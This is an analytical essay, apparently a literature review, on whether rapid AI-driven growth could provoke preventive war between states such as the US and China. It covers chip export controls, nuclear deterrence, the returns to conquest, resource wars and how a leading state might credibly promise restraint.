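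The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. In its report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the company's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

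The effect is visible in individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among China's largest by AI computing capacity. The campus has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

The controls have not kept Nvidia's chips out of China, however. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. That would equal about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's entire 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. The scale of the smuggling remains disputed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire,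 2026) examines the issues still unresolved after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive in December.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, but a new American rule closes that loophole, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. A change in American export policy could narrow the gap much faster than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

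China is closer to the United States in buildings and electricity than in computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, compared with 56 in the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it catch up. If chips became less scarce, or if growth came to depend mainly on building robots and factories, the current American lead in computing power would be a poor predictor of which economy would grow faster.

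### How large and how fast the power shift could be

If military power follows output, which may not be true between nuclear powers, a compounding lead makes the country that is behind the declining state. In Davidson's equation with the values above, that country's share falls by 5 points in the first five years and by 26 points in the next three. Its leaders might therefore see little danger until the shift was about to become very large and fast, which is when a deal is hardest to reach.

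If copying and trade let both countries grow at the same rate, output can multiply without a power shift. If the follower catches up, the leader becomes the declining state. Catching up can shift power by no more than the leader's present advantage, but that may be large. The United States has received about 88 percent of the computing power that it and China have added since 2022. If military power followed computing power, parity would reduce the American share of the two countries' combined power from about 88 percent to 50 percent. Huawei's production limits suggest that reaching parity would take many years unless the United States sold China far more chips. Export controls thus make a rapid American decline less likely and a rapid Chinese decline more likely.

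The faster the two economies grow, the larger the gap a given delay creates between them. The table shows how much larger the leader's economy is, assuming that both countries follow the same growth path but one starts later.

| Growth of both economies | Follower is 3 months behind | Follower is 1 year behind | Follower is 3 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year | 0.6% larger | 2.5% larger | 8% larger |
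| 30% a year | 7% larger | 30% larger | 2.2 times as large |
| Doubling every year | 19% larger | Twice as large | 8 times as large |
| Doubling every 3 months | Twice as large | 16 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

If output depended on model quality, China's current lag of a few months would matter little even at 30 percent growth. If it depended on chips, a three-year lag would more than double the leader's relative size. China is therefore most likely to be the declining state if very fast growth begins before about 2030, while it is still short of chips. If growth begins later, China's factories and power supply could make the United States the one that fears decline.

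## Whether a richer state could overcome nuclear deterrence

State A's falling share of output need not make it less secure if both states have nuclear weapons. Its safety depends mainly on its second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. If State A keeps that ability, State B cannot easily use its wealth to conquer State A, so State A has less to fear from waiting. If State B keeps it too, State A could be destroyed in retaliation if it attacks. Both effects discourage preventive war, but only while automation leaves nuclear deterrence intact.

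### Why wealth counts for less between nuclear powers

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon expects AGI to have large effects on armies and economies, but doubts it would let a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He builds on the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them against its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. A state that is losing on the battlefield can therefore still use them against those cities.

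North Korea is his main example. It has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population, and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined major power. Now its own nuclear arsenal protects it from invasion. The example isn't a pure test of nuclear deterrence, because North Korea can also easily hit Seoul with conventional missiles.

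In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet can force little on it that it really opposes. If State A and State B started with equal economies and grew 2.5 and 30 percent a year respectively, the gap between them would take 29 years to become that wide.

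Fearon compares conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. With nuclear weapons, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue may win even if it is much poorer. Nuclear powers can still fight, and the danger grows the more both sides care about the issue.

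### Disarming strikes and perfect defences

AGI could undermine State A's nuclear deterrent if it let State B destroy State A's nuclear forces before State A could use them, or stop everything State A launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy an entire arsenal almost at once, much of which is hidden or moving. If this took 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the whole strike would succeed only 37 percent of the time. For a 99 percent chance of success, each step could fail only once in 100,000 attempts. A real plan could tolerate some failures, but the attacker would also need to know its chances of success. Because it could not rehearse the strike against the real target, it would have to rely on simulations with many assumptions it could not check.

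The defender can also respond by adding decoys, dispersing its forces and isolating its command systems from outside networks, none of which requires AGI. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be impossible for any computer. Winter-Levy is unsure he would go that far. Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even harder to achieve, because a rival could overwhelm it or find another way to deliver its weapons.

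Fearon's argument depends on assuming some limits on what AGI can do. He concedes that he has no answer if it could control the minds of leaders or of the people who run nuclear forces. The first limits he would set are the laws of physics and the difficulty of predicting one-off events that depend on countless unseen details. A brilliant weapon design would also need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions by large organisations, which would give a rival time to respond.

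Winter-Levy accepts that AGI might make an existing arsenal more vulnerable for a while, but he guesses that few leaders would calmly plan a first strike. He worries more about preemptive attack during a crisis. He also points out that a government trying to repair a weakened deterrent might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons in case an attack cut off its leaders, which would make an accident more likely.

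### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

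Aschenbrenner expects economic growth to widen the leading state's advantage over its rival. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots can do physical work, and that the leader could then outproduce its rival in every kind of weapon. He believes such a lead would probably be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", because the leader could find and disable its rival's nuclear forces and intercept whatever survived.

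The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows what better technology can do to a conventional army, which Fearon does not dispute. The nuclear claim depends on the leader advancing faster than its rival can adapt. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates how hard adapting could be. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned new missile submarines had gone on its first deployment.

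Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes an economic version of the argument. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can always overwhelm its rival's defences for less than the rival spends on them. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's costs tenfold or more. If its interceptors fell to $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defending would cost less than attacking, and a disarming strike would no longer have to destroy every missile.

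A tenfold saving is a lot to expect from Pimpale's figures. Research and overheads make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall three- to fivefold. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, which involve more paperwork and require staff with security clearances.

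The rival's costs also matter. If State A had AI nearly as good as State B's, its missiles would become cheaper too. A tenfold fall in costs on both sides would leave the original ratio unchanged. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on a wide gap in AI that lasts long enough for State B to build what it has designed.

### Wearing a deterrent down

State B might prevail over State A without having to defeat its nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that an attacker probably could not be certain enough to risk a first strike. But it argues that a deterrent only gives a state time, which the state cannot use well without its own AI industry. On this view, the rival's economy and technology keep growing until the deterrent no longer works or the state relying on it collapses from within.

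The post argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent even if it reached AGI first, because China could use its own AI to keep improving its forces. Russia's arsenal is much larger than China's, but the post predicts that it would gradually become obsolete unless a country such as China helped, because Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI. The post concludes that smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to subdue.

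The post's main precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the economic strain of an arms race with a richer rival. But the Cold War lasted more than four decades, and the richer side could not dictate when or how it ended. A declining state would also have years to consider fighting. In Krainin's model, such slow, persistent decline can lead to preventive war.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

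Many researchers in the newer literature doubt that AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage, without ruling it out. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They think it is far from clear that this is possible, and report that Coates, in a forthcoming study, judges it unlikely.

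Whether a richer state could overcome nuclear deterrence depends largely on how far behind its rival is in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose own AI was only slightly less advanced. If Chinese models remain only months behind American ones, deterrence is more likely to hold, unless the American lead starts to compound.

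Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, provided that rivals can adapt as fast as AI creates new threats. If they cannot, one side's forces may be exposed for dangerous periods. A rival would notice the other side building a vast missile defence system and could respond, but it might not notice that the other side had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States sometimes tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

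Academic theorists and American policymakers have long disagreed about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Most theorists hold that a partly successful first strike is worthless, because retaliation with even a tenth of a large arsenal would be catastrophic. American policy has treated the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. If leaders take the second view, AI could weaken deterrence well before a perfect strike became possible.

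Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and found no consensus on what security would require in a world with powerful AI. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a commentary on their paper, they distinguish two cases. If AI's benefits are gradual, a country that is behind loses more from a war than from falling further behind. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, the country may feel it has to strike before it loses the chance.

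The doubts about a disarming strike therefore restrain State B more than State A. State B would need to be almost certain of success before trying one, whereas State A might consider a preventive attack if it merely suspected that its deterrent would soon fail.

### How nuclear costs change the growth threshold

In the earlier bargaining example, State A attacks if later output will be more than about 1.6 times today's. If war would destroy 95 percent of everything instead of 20 percent, and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to about 48 times. At 30 percent annual growth, output would take almost 15 years to grow that much.

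| Share of everything that war destroys | Growth threshold if State A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 50 percent | Growth threshold if it falls from 60 percent to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6-fold | State A attacks even without growth |
| 90% | 24-fold | 4-fold |
| 95% | 48-fold | 8-fold |
| 99% | About 250-fold | 41-fold |

The dispute over a decisive advantage matters because, if State A expects to become defenceless, an eightfold increase in output is enough to make it attack, even in a war that destroys 95 percent of everything (last column). The threshold also drops if growth never stops. With the original fall to 50 percent, growth of 24 percent per period would then be enough, or about 4.5 percent a year if a period lasts five years.

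Even the 48-fold figure is a weak guide, because the model assumes that twice the output is worth exactly twice as much, even when national survival is at stake. At that threshold, peace would give State A 2.5 percent of later output, which is worth more than all of today's output. War would give it a 60 percent chance of twice that amount and a 40 percent chance of nothing. After State A's immediate losses from war are subtracted, the two choices have equal value in the model, though few governments would consider them equally good.

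A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the same weakness. It says that a nuclear first strike is worthwhile if the prize exceeds

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*,

where *π* is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. More destructive retaliation raises the threshold, as it should. But if the cost of attacking is negligible and the prize is worth ten times the damage, a 9 percent chance of success is enough. A government would have to accept a 91 percent chance of nuclear retaliation because the prize was large.

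A government that puts survival first might care about growth only if it changes the government's chances of surviving. Suppose State A thinks it has a 30 percent chance of surviving as a nation if it attacks. If it thinks waiting gives it a 90 percent chance, it should wait, however large the future economy will be. If it thinks waiting gives it only a 20 percent chance, because State B will probably destroy it later, it should attack even if output never grows.

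Leaders may not value everything a war destroys, either. In a discussion below the LessWrong post, its author warns that automation could give governments less practical reason to protect civilians, since neither industry nor the army would depend on them. Leaders who felt safe themselves might then take greater nuclear risks.

### Invasion and subordination

Nuclear weapons protect a state best against invasion, but may do much less to preserve its influence, markets or great-power status. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney counts a state as almost totally disempowered if a rival removes its regime or if it loses its great-power status. A secure arsenal might prevent the first but do little about the second. The Soviet Union, for example, still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up.

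A much richer State B could also make many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. Suppose State A would threaten nuclear war only to avoid losing more than a tenth of what it has at once, and State B takes a twentieth of what remains each time. After ten such demands, State A has lost 40 percent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this strategy but calls it dangerous, because nobody can be sure which demand will provoke a leader to escalate.

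Fearon is more confident that a poorer nuclear power can resist. Such a state can answer any threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, so he expects AGI to add little to the coercive power states already have over one another. Winter-Levy likewise calls the record of sanctions and cyberattacks against nuclear powers very mixed. But both arguments concern matters the weaker state cares about intensely. Fearon accepts that an early lead in AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power.

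If State A has a secure arsenal, it has more reason to fear subordination than conquest. A full-scale attack on State B would be a poor remedy, since State A would risk destruction to avoid an outcome its people could survive. Sabotage and other limited attacks would be more tempting, especially if State A thought State B would not risk nuclear war over them.

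## What states want and what conquest would bring them

In Drexler's abundance argument, wealth is something a state consumes, so State A should welcome any growth that doubles its income. Scholars of international relations have long debated whether states think this way. A state makes an absolute gain when it has more than before, and a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's.

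### Why a state might mind who gains more

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperation, because a rival could use the larger gain to harm them. Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula in 1988. If State A gains *V* and State B gains *W*, the outcome is worth

*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to State A, where *k* measures how much State A minds State B's lead. Grieco expected *k* to be higher between rivals than between allies. Suppose each state starts with 1, and automation doubles State A's wealth but multiplies State B's by ten. State A gains 1 and State B gains 9, so State A values the outcome at 1 − 8*k*. If *k* is more than one-eighth, State A would prefer that neither had grown.

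Grieco's formula takes the concern for relative gains as given. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it to the constraints that states face. The states in his model care only about their own wealth. But if a rival can use force, falling behind it today may mean losing wealth to it later. States therefore act as if relative gains mattered when the losses from fighting are low enough to make force an option, but not when those losses are too high.

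State A could double its wealth and still end up worse off. Suppose it starts with 1 and is in no danger of attack, and growth then leaves it with 2 and State B with 10. If the odds of winning a war depend on the square of each side's wealth, they are now 25 to 1 in State B's favour, a 96 percent chance of winning. If war destroys 2 percent of the two states' combined wealth, State B can expect to have about 11.3 after attacking, or 1.3 more than it already has. State A would have to hand over at least that much to prevent an attack, leaving it with at most 0.7.

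| Share of all wealth that war destroys | Least State A must hand over to prevent an attack | What State A has left | Value of *k* that gives the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 1.62 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

State A always cares only about its own wealth, but it behaves like a state with a high *k* when war would destroy little and like one with a *k* of zero when war would destroy a lot. The effect disappears once war would destroy more than about 13 percent of all wealth, as a nuclear war probably would. It also depends on wealth giving a disproportionate military advantage. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the wealth, State B could expect an attack to leave it with only what it already had, minus the damage.

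The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell's work to argue that the traditional debate confuses cause and effect, because a state's concern for relative gains itself needs explaining. As an example of two states dividing a fixed good, it cites China and India, which reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border in 1993. India got less than it wanted, and the post treats any goodwill that followed as a separate benefit. Automation could likewise bring large benefits without creating more disputed land, although richer states could afford to pay more for it.

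Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. If a deal gives State A 4 units and State B 6, and they are the only two states, A falls behind. If A also has two other rivals, who gain nothing, its three rivals gain an average of 2, which is less than A gains. Competition over advanced AI is close to the two-state case because the United States and China lead in both models and computing power.

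States can also want military power for purposes other than conquest. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models arms as influencing how states settle disputed issues, as well as deterring attacks and taking territory. Paying for deterrence makes the status quo less valuable to a state, so war becomes relatively more attractive and its rival has to arm more. State A could therefore worry about State B's growing wealth even if A were certain that B did not want its land.

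### Why development may make conquest less profitable

The earlier bargaining example assumes that the winner of a war gets everything that survives, but real conquerors may get much less. Suppose instead that each state holds half of the economy, and the winner keeps its own half but can use only part of the loser's.

| Part of the loser's economy that the winner can use | Growth factor above which State A attacks |
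|---|---|
| All of it | 1.6 |
| Half of it | 2.7 |
| None of it | 4.8 |

Poor returns from conquest make a preventive war less likely, but they don't remove the motive, because victory would still protect what State A already has.

Several scholars argue that economic development has reduced the returns to conquest. When land was the main source of wealth, a conqueror who took the land also took most of what it produced. Richard Rosecrance argued in the 1980s that trade is a better way to prosper, and that a state that conquers a trading partner destroys a market for its own exports. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke argued that developed countries usually find it cheaper to buy what they need than to seize and govern the places that produce it. In *Productive Pacifists* (2020), Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues connect the decline of conquest to states' sources of income, arguing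 that states that depend on income from land still have strong economic motives to take territory.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, gives several reasons to doubt that conquering an advanced economy would be profitable, even if its people did not resist. The most skilled people are often the most able to leave, and machines lose much of their value without the workers trained to run them. Investors fear that an occupier will confiscate their money, so they stop financing risky new ideas. An occupier also has to check that people are working, which is hard when their work is mental. A supervisor may not be able to tell whether an engineer is solving a problem or wasting time, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation.

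Conquest also brings less when production is spread across countries. A conqueror who captured a car industry could once make whole cars. If the engines, body panels and transmissions now come from different countries, the conqueror may get only a transmission factory. Its foreign customers would look for other suppliers, and without their investment the factory would soon become outdated. Advanced firms also develop technology jointly across borders, as IBM, Siemens and Toshiba did when they shared the cost of a new chip in 1992. An invader might get only part of a technology and destroy a partner that its own firms needed.

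Brooks does not consider any of these arguments decisive alone, but thinks that together they strongly suggest the benefits of conquering the most advanced countries have declined. His case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because nobody has conquered such a country since these changes took place.

### Who would receive the gains

A war can be profitable for a ruler but not for the population. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (Fearon, 2008) models two countries of equal size in which everyone earns the same income. Governments can take only part of this income, because people hide it if taxes are too high. An autocrat who wins a war can tax both populations, but citizens of a democracy gain no one to exploit if they give the conquered people equal rights.

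In the table below, each person earns 1 in peacetime, a government can take at most 40 percent, and war permanently destroys 20 percent of income. When the two sides need arms, they spend 10 percent of income on them. The autocrat's figures are revenue after arms spending, divided by the original country's population.

| | Peace | Victory | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of a democracy facing a similar democracy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
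| Citizen of a democracy that exploits conquered people, facing another of the same kind | 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| Autocrat facing another autocrat | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0 |

The citizens in the first row would lose from war even if they were certain to win, so neither democracy needs to arm against the other. Fearon calls the second kind of democracy "colonialist". Its citizens can gain from victory, but they must share the gains among themselves.

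Peace between two autocrats depends on deterrence, which can become too expensive. Suppose their utility rises with the square root of revenue, they care mainly about the long run, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the arms. Peace is then possible only if war would destroy at least 41 percent of income. If war would destroy less, no level of arms is enough, because spending more on arms also gives each ruler more reason to defeat the other and stop paying for them. Multiplying every income by ten does not change this threshold.

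A democracy may attack an autocracy for the same reason, as victory would let it stop paying for defence. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, similarly explains the Iraq War by the cost of arming during the preceding peace. To explain the close relations among Western countries, Coe also theorises that countries have little to fight over if they have representative governments and their economies are similar in size, highly integrated and easily disrupted.

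These results offer limited reassurance about the United States and China, because China does not have a representative government. Automation could also weaken the conditions for peace between two democracies, since Fearon's result applies to countries at a similar economic level. Suppose two states have equal populations, and each person earns 1 in State A, while automation has raised income to 9 per person in State B. If State A conquered State B and shared income equally among everyone, each person would have 4 even if the war destroyed a fifth of the combined income. This is an inference from Fearon's assumptions and leaves out the difficulty of defeating a much richer country.

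### What occupiers have managed to take

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman challenged the view that modern populations make occupation unprofitable by resisting it. He studied five cases: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923 and 1924, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied Western Europe, and the Soviet sphere in Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and extract a great deal. Where occupation was less profitable, as in Belgium, he argued that the occupiers had not been ruthless enough. He considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered industrial economy is worth half as much as a committed ally's.

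Occupied France is the clearest example of what a conqueror can extract. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Germany initially charged France 400 million francs a day, more than the occupation authorities could spend, and the charge had reached 500 million by 1943. Germany also took 92 percent of France's oil and put about a tenth of the French labour force to work in German factories. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that the payments alone required the French to consume 16 percent less for twenty years.

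Brooks doubts that such cases are typical. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer and hold, and a population that fights hard enough to prevent this would probably also be hard to exploit. Germany's success in France is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared in Britain. Liberman's only case from after 1945 is the Soviet empire, which Brooks considers poor support for Liberman's argument. One RAND study estimated the empire's cost at 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of the money going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report to the Soviet premier still put the annual subsidy to allies there at $17 billion.

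Liberman's claim is also narrower than his title suggests. He counts what an occupier can extract, but leaves out the cost of winning the territory and any retaliation by other states. He accepts that conquest is usually unprofitable once these are included. His evidence shows only that a government cannot rely on its people's resistance to make the country an unprofitable target.

### What automation could change

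Liberman and Brooks wrote about economies that depended on human workers, so applying their arguments to an automated economy is an inference. It suggests that automation would weaken several obstacles to profitable conquest. AI workers do not go on strike, and an occupier that controlled the factories, robots and power stations might need little help from the population. Even where people still worked, AI could make it cheaper to watch them. Liberman had already argued that computers and cameras help an occupier at least as much as they help a resistance movement.

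Automation could also change the result for democracies that exploit conquered people. Fearon limits taxation because people can hide income, but large data centres and factories are hard to hide. Suppose the citizens of such a democracy have an 80 percent chance of winning, war destroys 20 percent of income, and neither side pays for arms in peacetime. If governments can take 30 percent of income, each citizen can expect 0.94 from war, compared with 1 from peace. If governments can take 90 percent, each citizen can expect 1.23 from war. War is the better choice once governments can take more than about 42 percent.

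An automated economy could still be difficult to capture intact. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its forces found that the money in Kuwaiti bank accounts had already left the country electronically. The owners of an AI system could likewise copy it abroad and delete it from the captured computers, leaving the occupier with only the hardware. That hardware would become outdated, and replacing it would require chips from a supply chain that crosses many countries. A captured data centre may fare much like Brooks's transmission factory. But a conqueror that already had equally good AI could run it on the captured machines.

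Conquest does not become more attractive if its gains rise tenfold but the attacker must also give up ten times as much output to fight. That would happen if automation raised only civilian productivity, because people and machines used for war cannot produce anything else. If the attacker's military productivity also rose tenfold, the attacker would need only a tenth of the resources for the same campaign and would lose no more output than before. Conquest would then be much more attractive, unless the defender's forces had improved just as much.

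### Land, energy and minerals

If machines can do most work, labour may become cheap while land, energy and minerals remain scarce. The value of these resources would then depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace them. Suppose a resource in fixed supply earns 5 percent of total income today, and automation multiplies the supply of all other inputs.

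| Everything else used in production, relative to today | Resource's share of income if it is hard to replace (elasticity 0.5) | Resource's share of income if it is easy to replace (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 34% | 1.6% |
| 100 times | 84% | 0.5% |

In the hard-to-replace case, the last row implies that total output rises about 17-fold while the resource's earnings rise about 280-fold. A country could therefore become much richer and also have much more to gain from seizing territory. Development would no longer favour peace in the way Rosecrance and Gartzke expected, because the valuable assets would again be ones an army could occupy.

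In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Michael Golosov and colleagues model a country that owns a limited stock of a resource and sells it to another, which can arm itself and seize what remains. The price rises as the stock shrinks. Whether this strengthens or weakens the incentive for war depends on how strongly demand responds to the price.

A resource becomes more worth seizing as it runs out if demand for it is inelastic, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by less than 1 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, so that purchases fall by about half a percent, halving the supply makes the price four times as high and doubles total spending on the resource. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that war may then become inevitable. When demand is elastic, the incentive to seize the resource weakens over time. If the elasticity is 2, for example, halving the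 supply raises the price by only 41 percent, and total spending falls by 29 percent.

Competition among resource owners adds to the danger of war because each firm extracts and sells without considering that its sales bring war closer. The government of the resource-rich country can sometimes prevent war by controlling prices and quantities, which slows extraction when demand is inelastic. But it cannot commit to future terms, and the buyer may arm to get better terms. Regulation can therefore cause a war that a competitive market would have avoided.

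The published result concerns a resource that runs out, whereas automation would make resources scarcer mainly by raising demand. The same reasoning should apply if supply cannot keep up, but automation could also expand supply. Robots could build solar panels and open mines, and AI could find substitutes for rare materials. Energy may become cheap even if land in useful places does not. The danger of war would be greatest if factories multiplied faster than mines and power stations, which could happen for a few years even if resources eventually became plentiful.

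Taking such resources from a nuclear-armed rival's own territory would remain extremely dangerous. Deposits in weaker countries, on the seabed or in space would be easier targets, because threats of nuclear retaliation over them would be less credible. Even if State A accepted that it could never profitably occupy State B, it might still fight to stop State B from taking control of those deposits.

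## Whether the richer state can promise restraint

If State B could bind itself to share its output and leave State A alone, growth would make peace easy to secure. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney says that accepting a rival's superintelligence would be far better than risking a nuclear war if the rival could guarantee to share the resulting abundance and not use its power against others.

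A state far enough ahead could break a promise of restraint without fear of punishment, as Cotton-Barratt also argued. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent.

### How much trust State A needs

State A does not need complete trust. Suppose State B promises it a share *s* of later output, and State A thinks there is a probability *k* that State B will keep its word. If State B breaks the promise, State A gets only *f*, the share it can still defend by threatening war. Let *w* be the share it could expect from attacking now. Once later output is much larger than today's, State A stays at peace if

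*ks* + (1 − *k*)*f* ≥ *w*.

In the earlier bargaining example, *w* is 48 percent. If State A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 50 percent, *f* is 40 percent. If State A becomes defenceless, *f* is zero.

| Share that State B promises | Trust needed if State A can still defend 40 percent | Trust needed if State A becomes defenceless |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 96% |
| 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 90% | 16% | 53% |

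State A needs less trust to accept a generous promise, but State B also saves more by breaking it. If State A can defend 40 percent of output, State B saves 10 percent by breaking a promise of 50 percent, and half of all output by breaking a promise of 90 percent.

The size of the economy does not appear in the inequality. Keeping the peace requires raising *k*, *s* or *f*, or lowering *w*.

### Making a broken promise costly

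Patell and Guest examine how the United States, in State B's position, could raise *k* by showing that it would not "trample" its rivals, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. In their model, a government is either restrained and would gain nothing from trampling, or aggressive and would gain a lot. State B first makes some sacrifice. State A observes this and decides whether to attack, without knowing which kind of government it faces. If State A holds back, State B becomes dominant and decides whether to trample it.

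The paper distinguishes four kinds of cost by when State B incurs them and whether they depend on its later behaviour. In the table, an aggressive State B would gain 10 from trampling, and the cost is 12.

| Kind of cost | Example | State B's payoff if it keeps its word | State B's payoff if it breaks its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: State B pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters and allies would enforce | 0 | −2 |
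| Sunk: State B pays now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI systems respect sovereignty | −12 | −2 |
| Installment: State B pays later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | −12 | −2 |
| Reducible: State B pays now but recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Assets left with a third party | 0 | −2 |

Only tying hands and reducible costs give an aggressive State B a reason to keep its promise, and only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Sunk costs do not even distinguish an aggressive government from a restrained one, because an aggressive government will accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. The aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding an early attack, since it expects to dominate its rivals later.

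Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making the penalty work. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would hurt State B today may matter little once that state is dominant. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the United States benefited. A dominant state might not need good relations with other countries either. It might still prefer being an admired, prosperous country to being a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that this preference alone would make its promise credible.

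Congress could raise the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-directed strike might meet neither condition. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons would soon be ready.

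The second obstacle is the type shift problem. State B's leaders may be sincere today, but power may change them, and their successors may not be sincere. If the penalty would restrain only a government that was already restrained, State A holds back only when the chance that State B turns aggressive is at most *c*/*L*, where *c* is State A's loss from fighting now and *L* is its loss if State B trampled it.

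If *c* is 20 and *L* is 100, State A can tolerate up to a 20 percent chance of a change. If the chance is 3 percent each year, the promise is good enough for seven years but not for eight. Growth would lower the limit to 2 percent if it raised *L* tenfold and left *c* unchanged. If *c* also rose tenfold, because fighting now would make State A lose the growth, the limit would stay at 20 percent.

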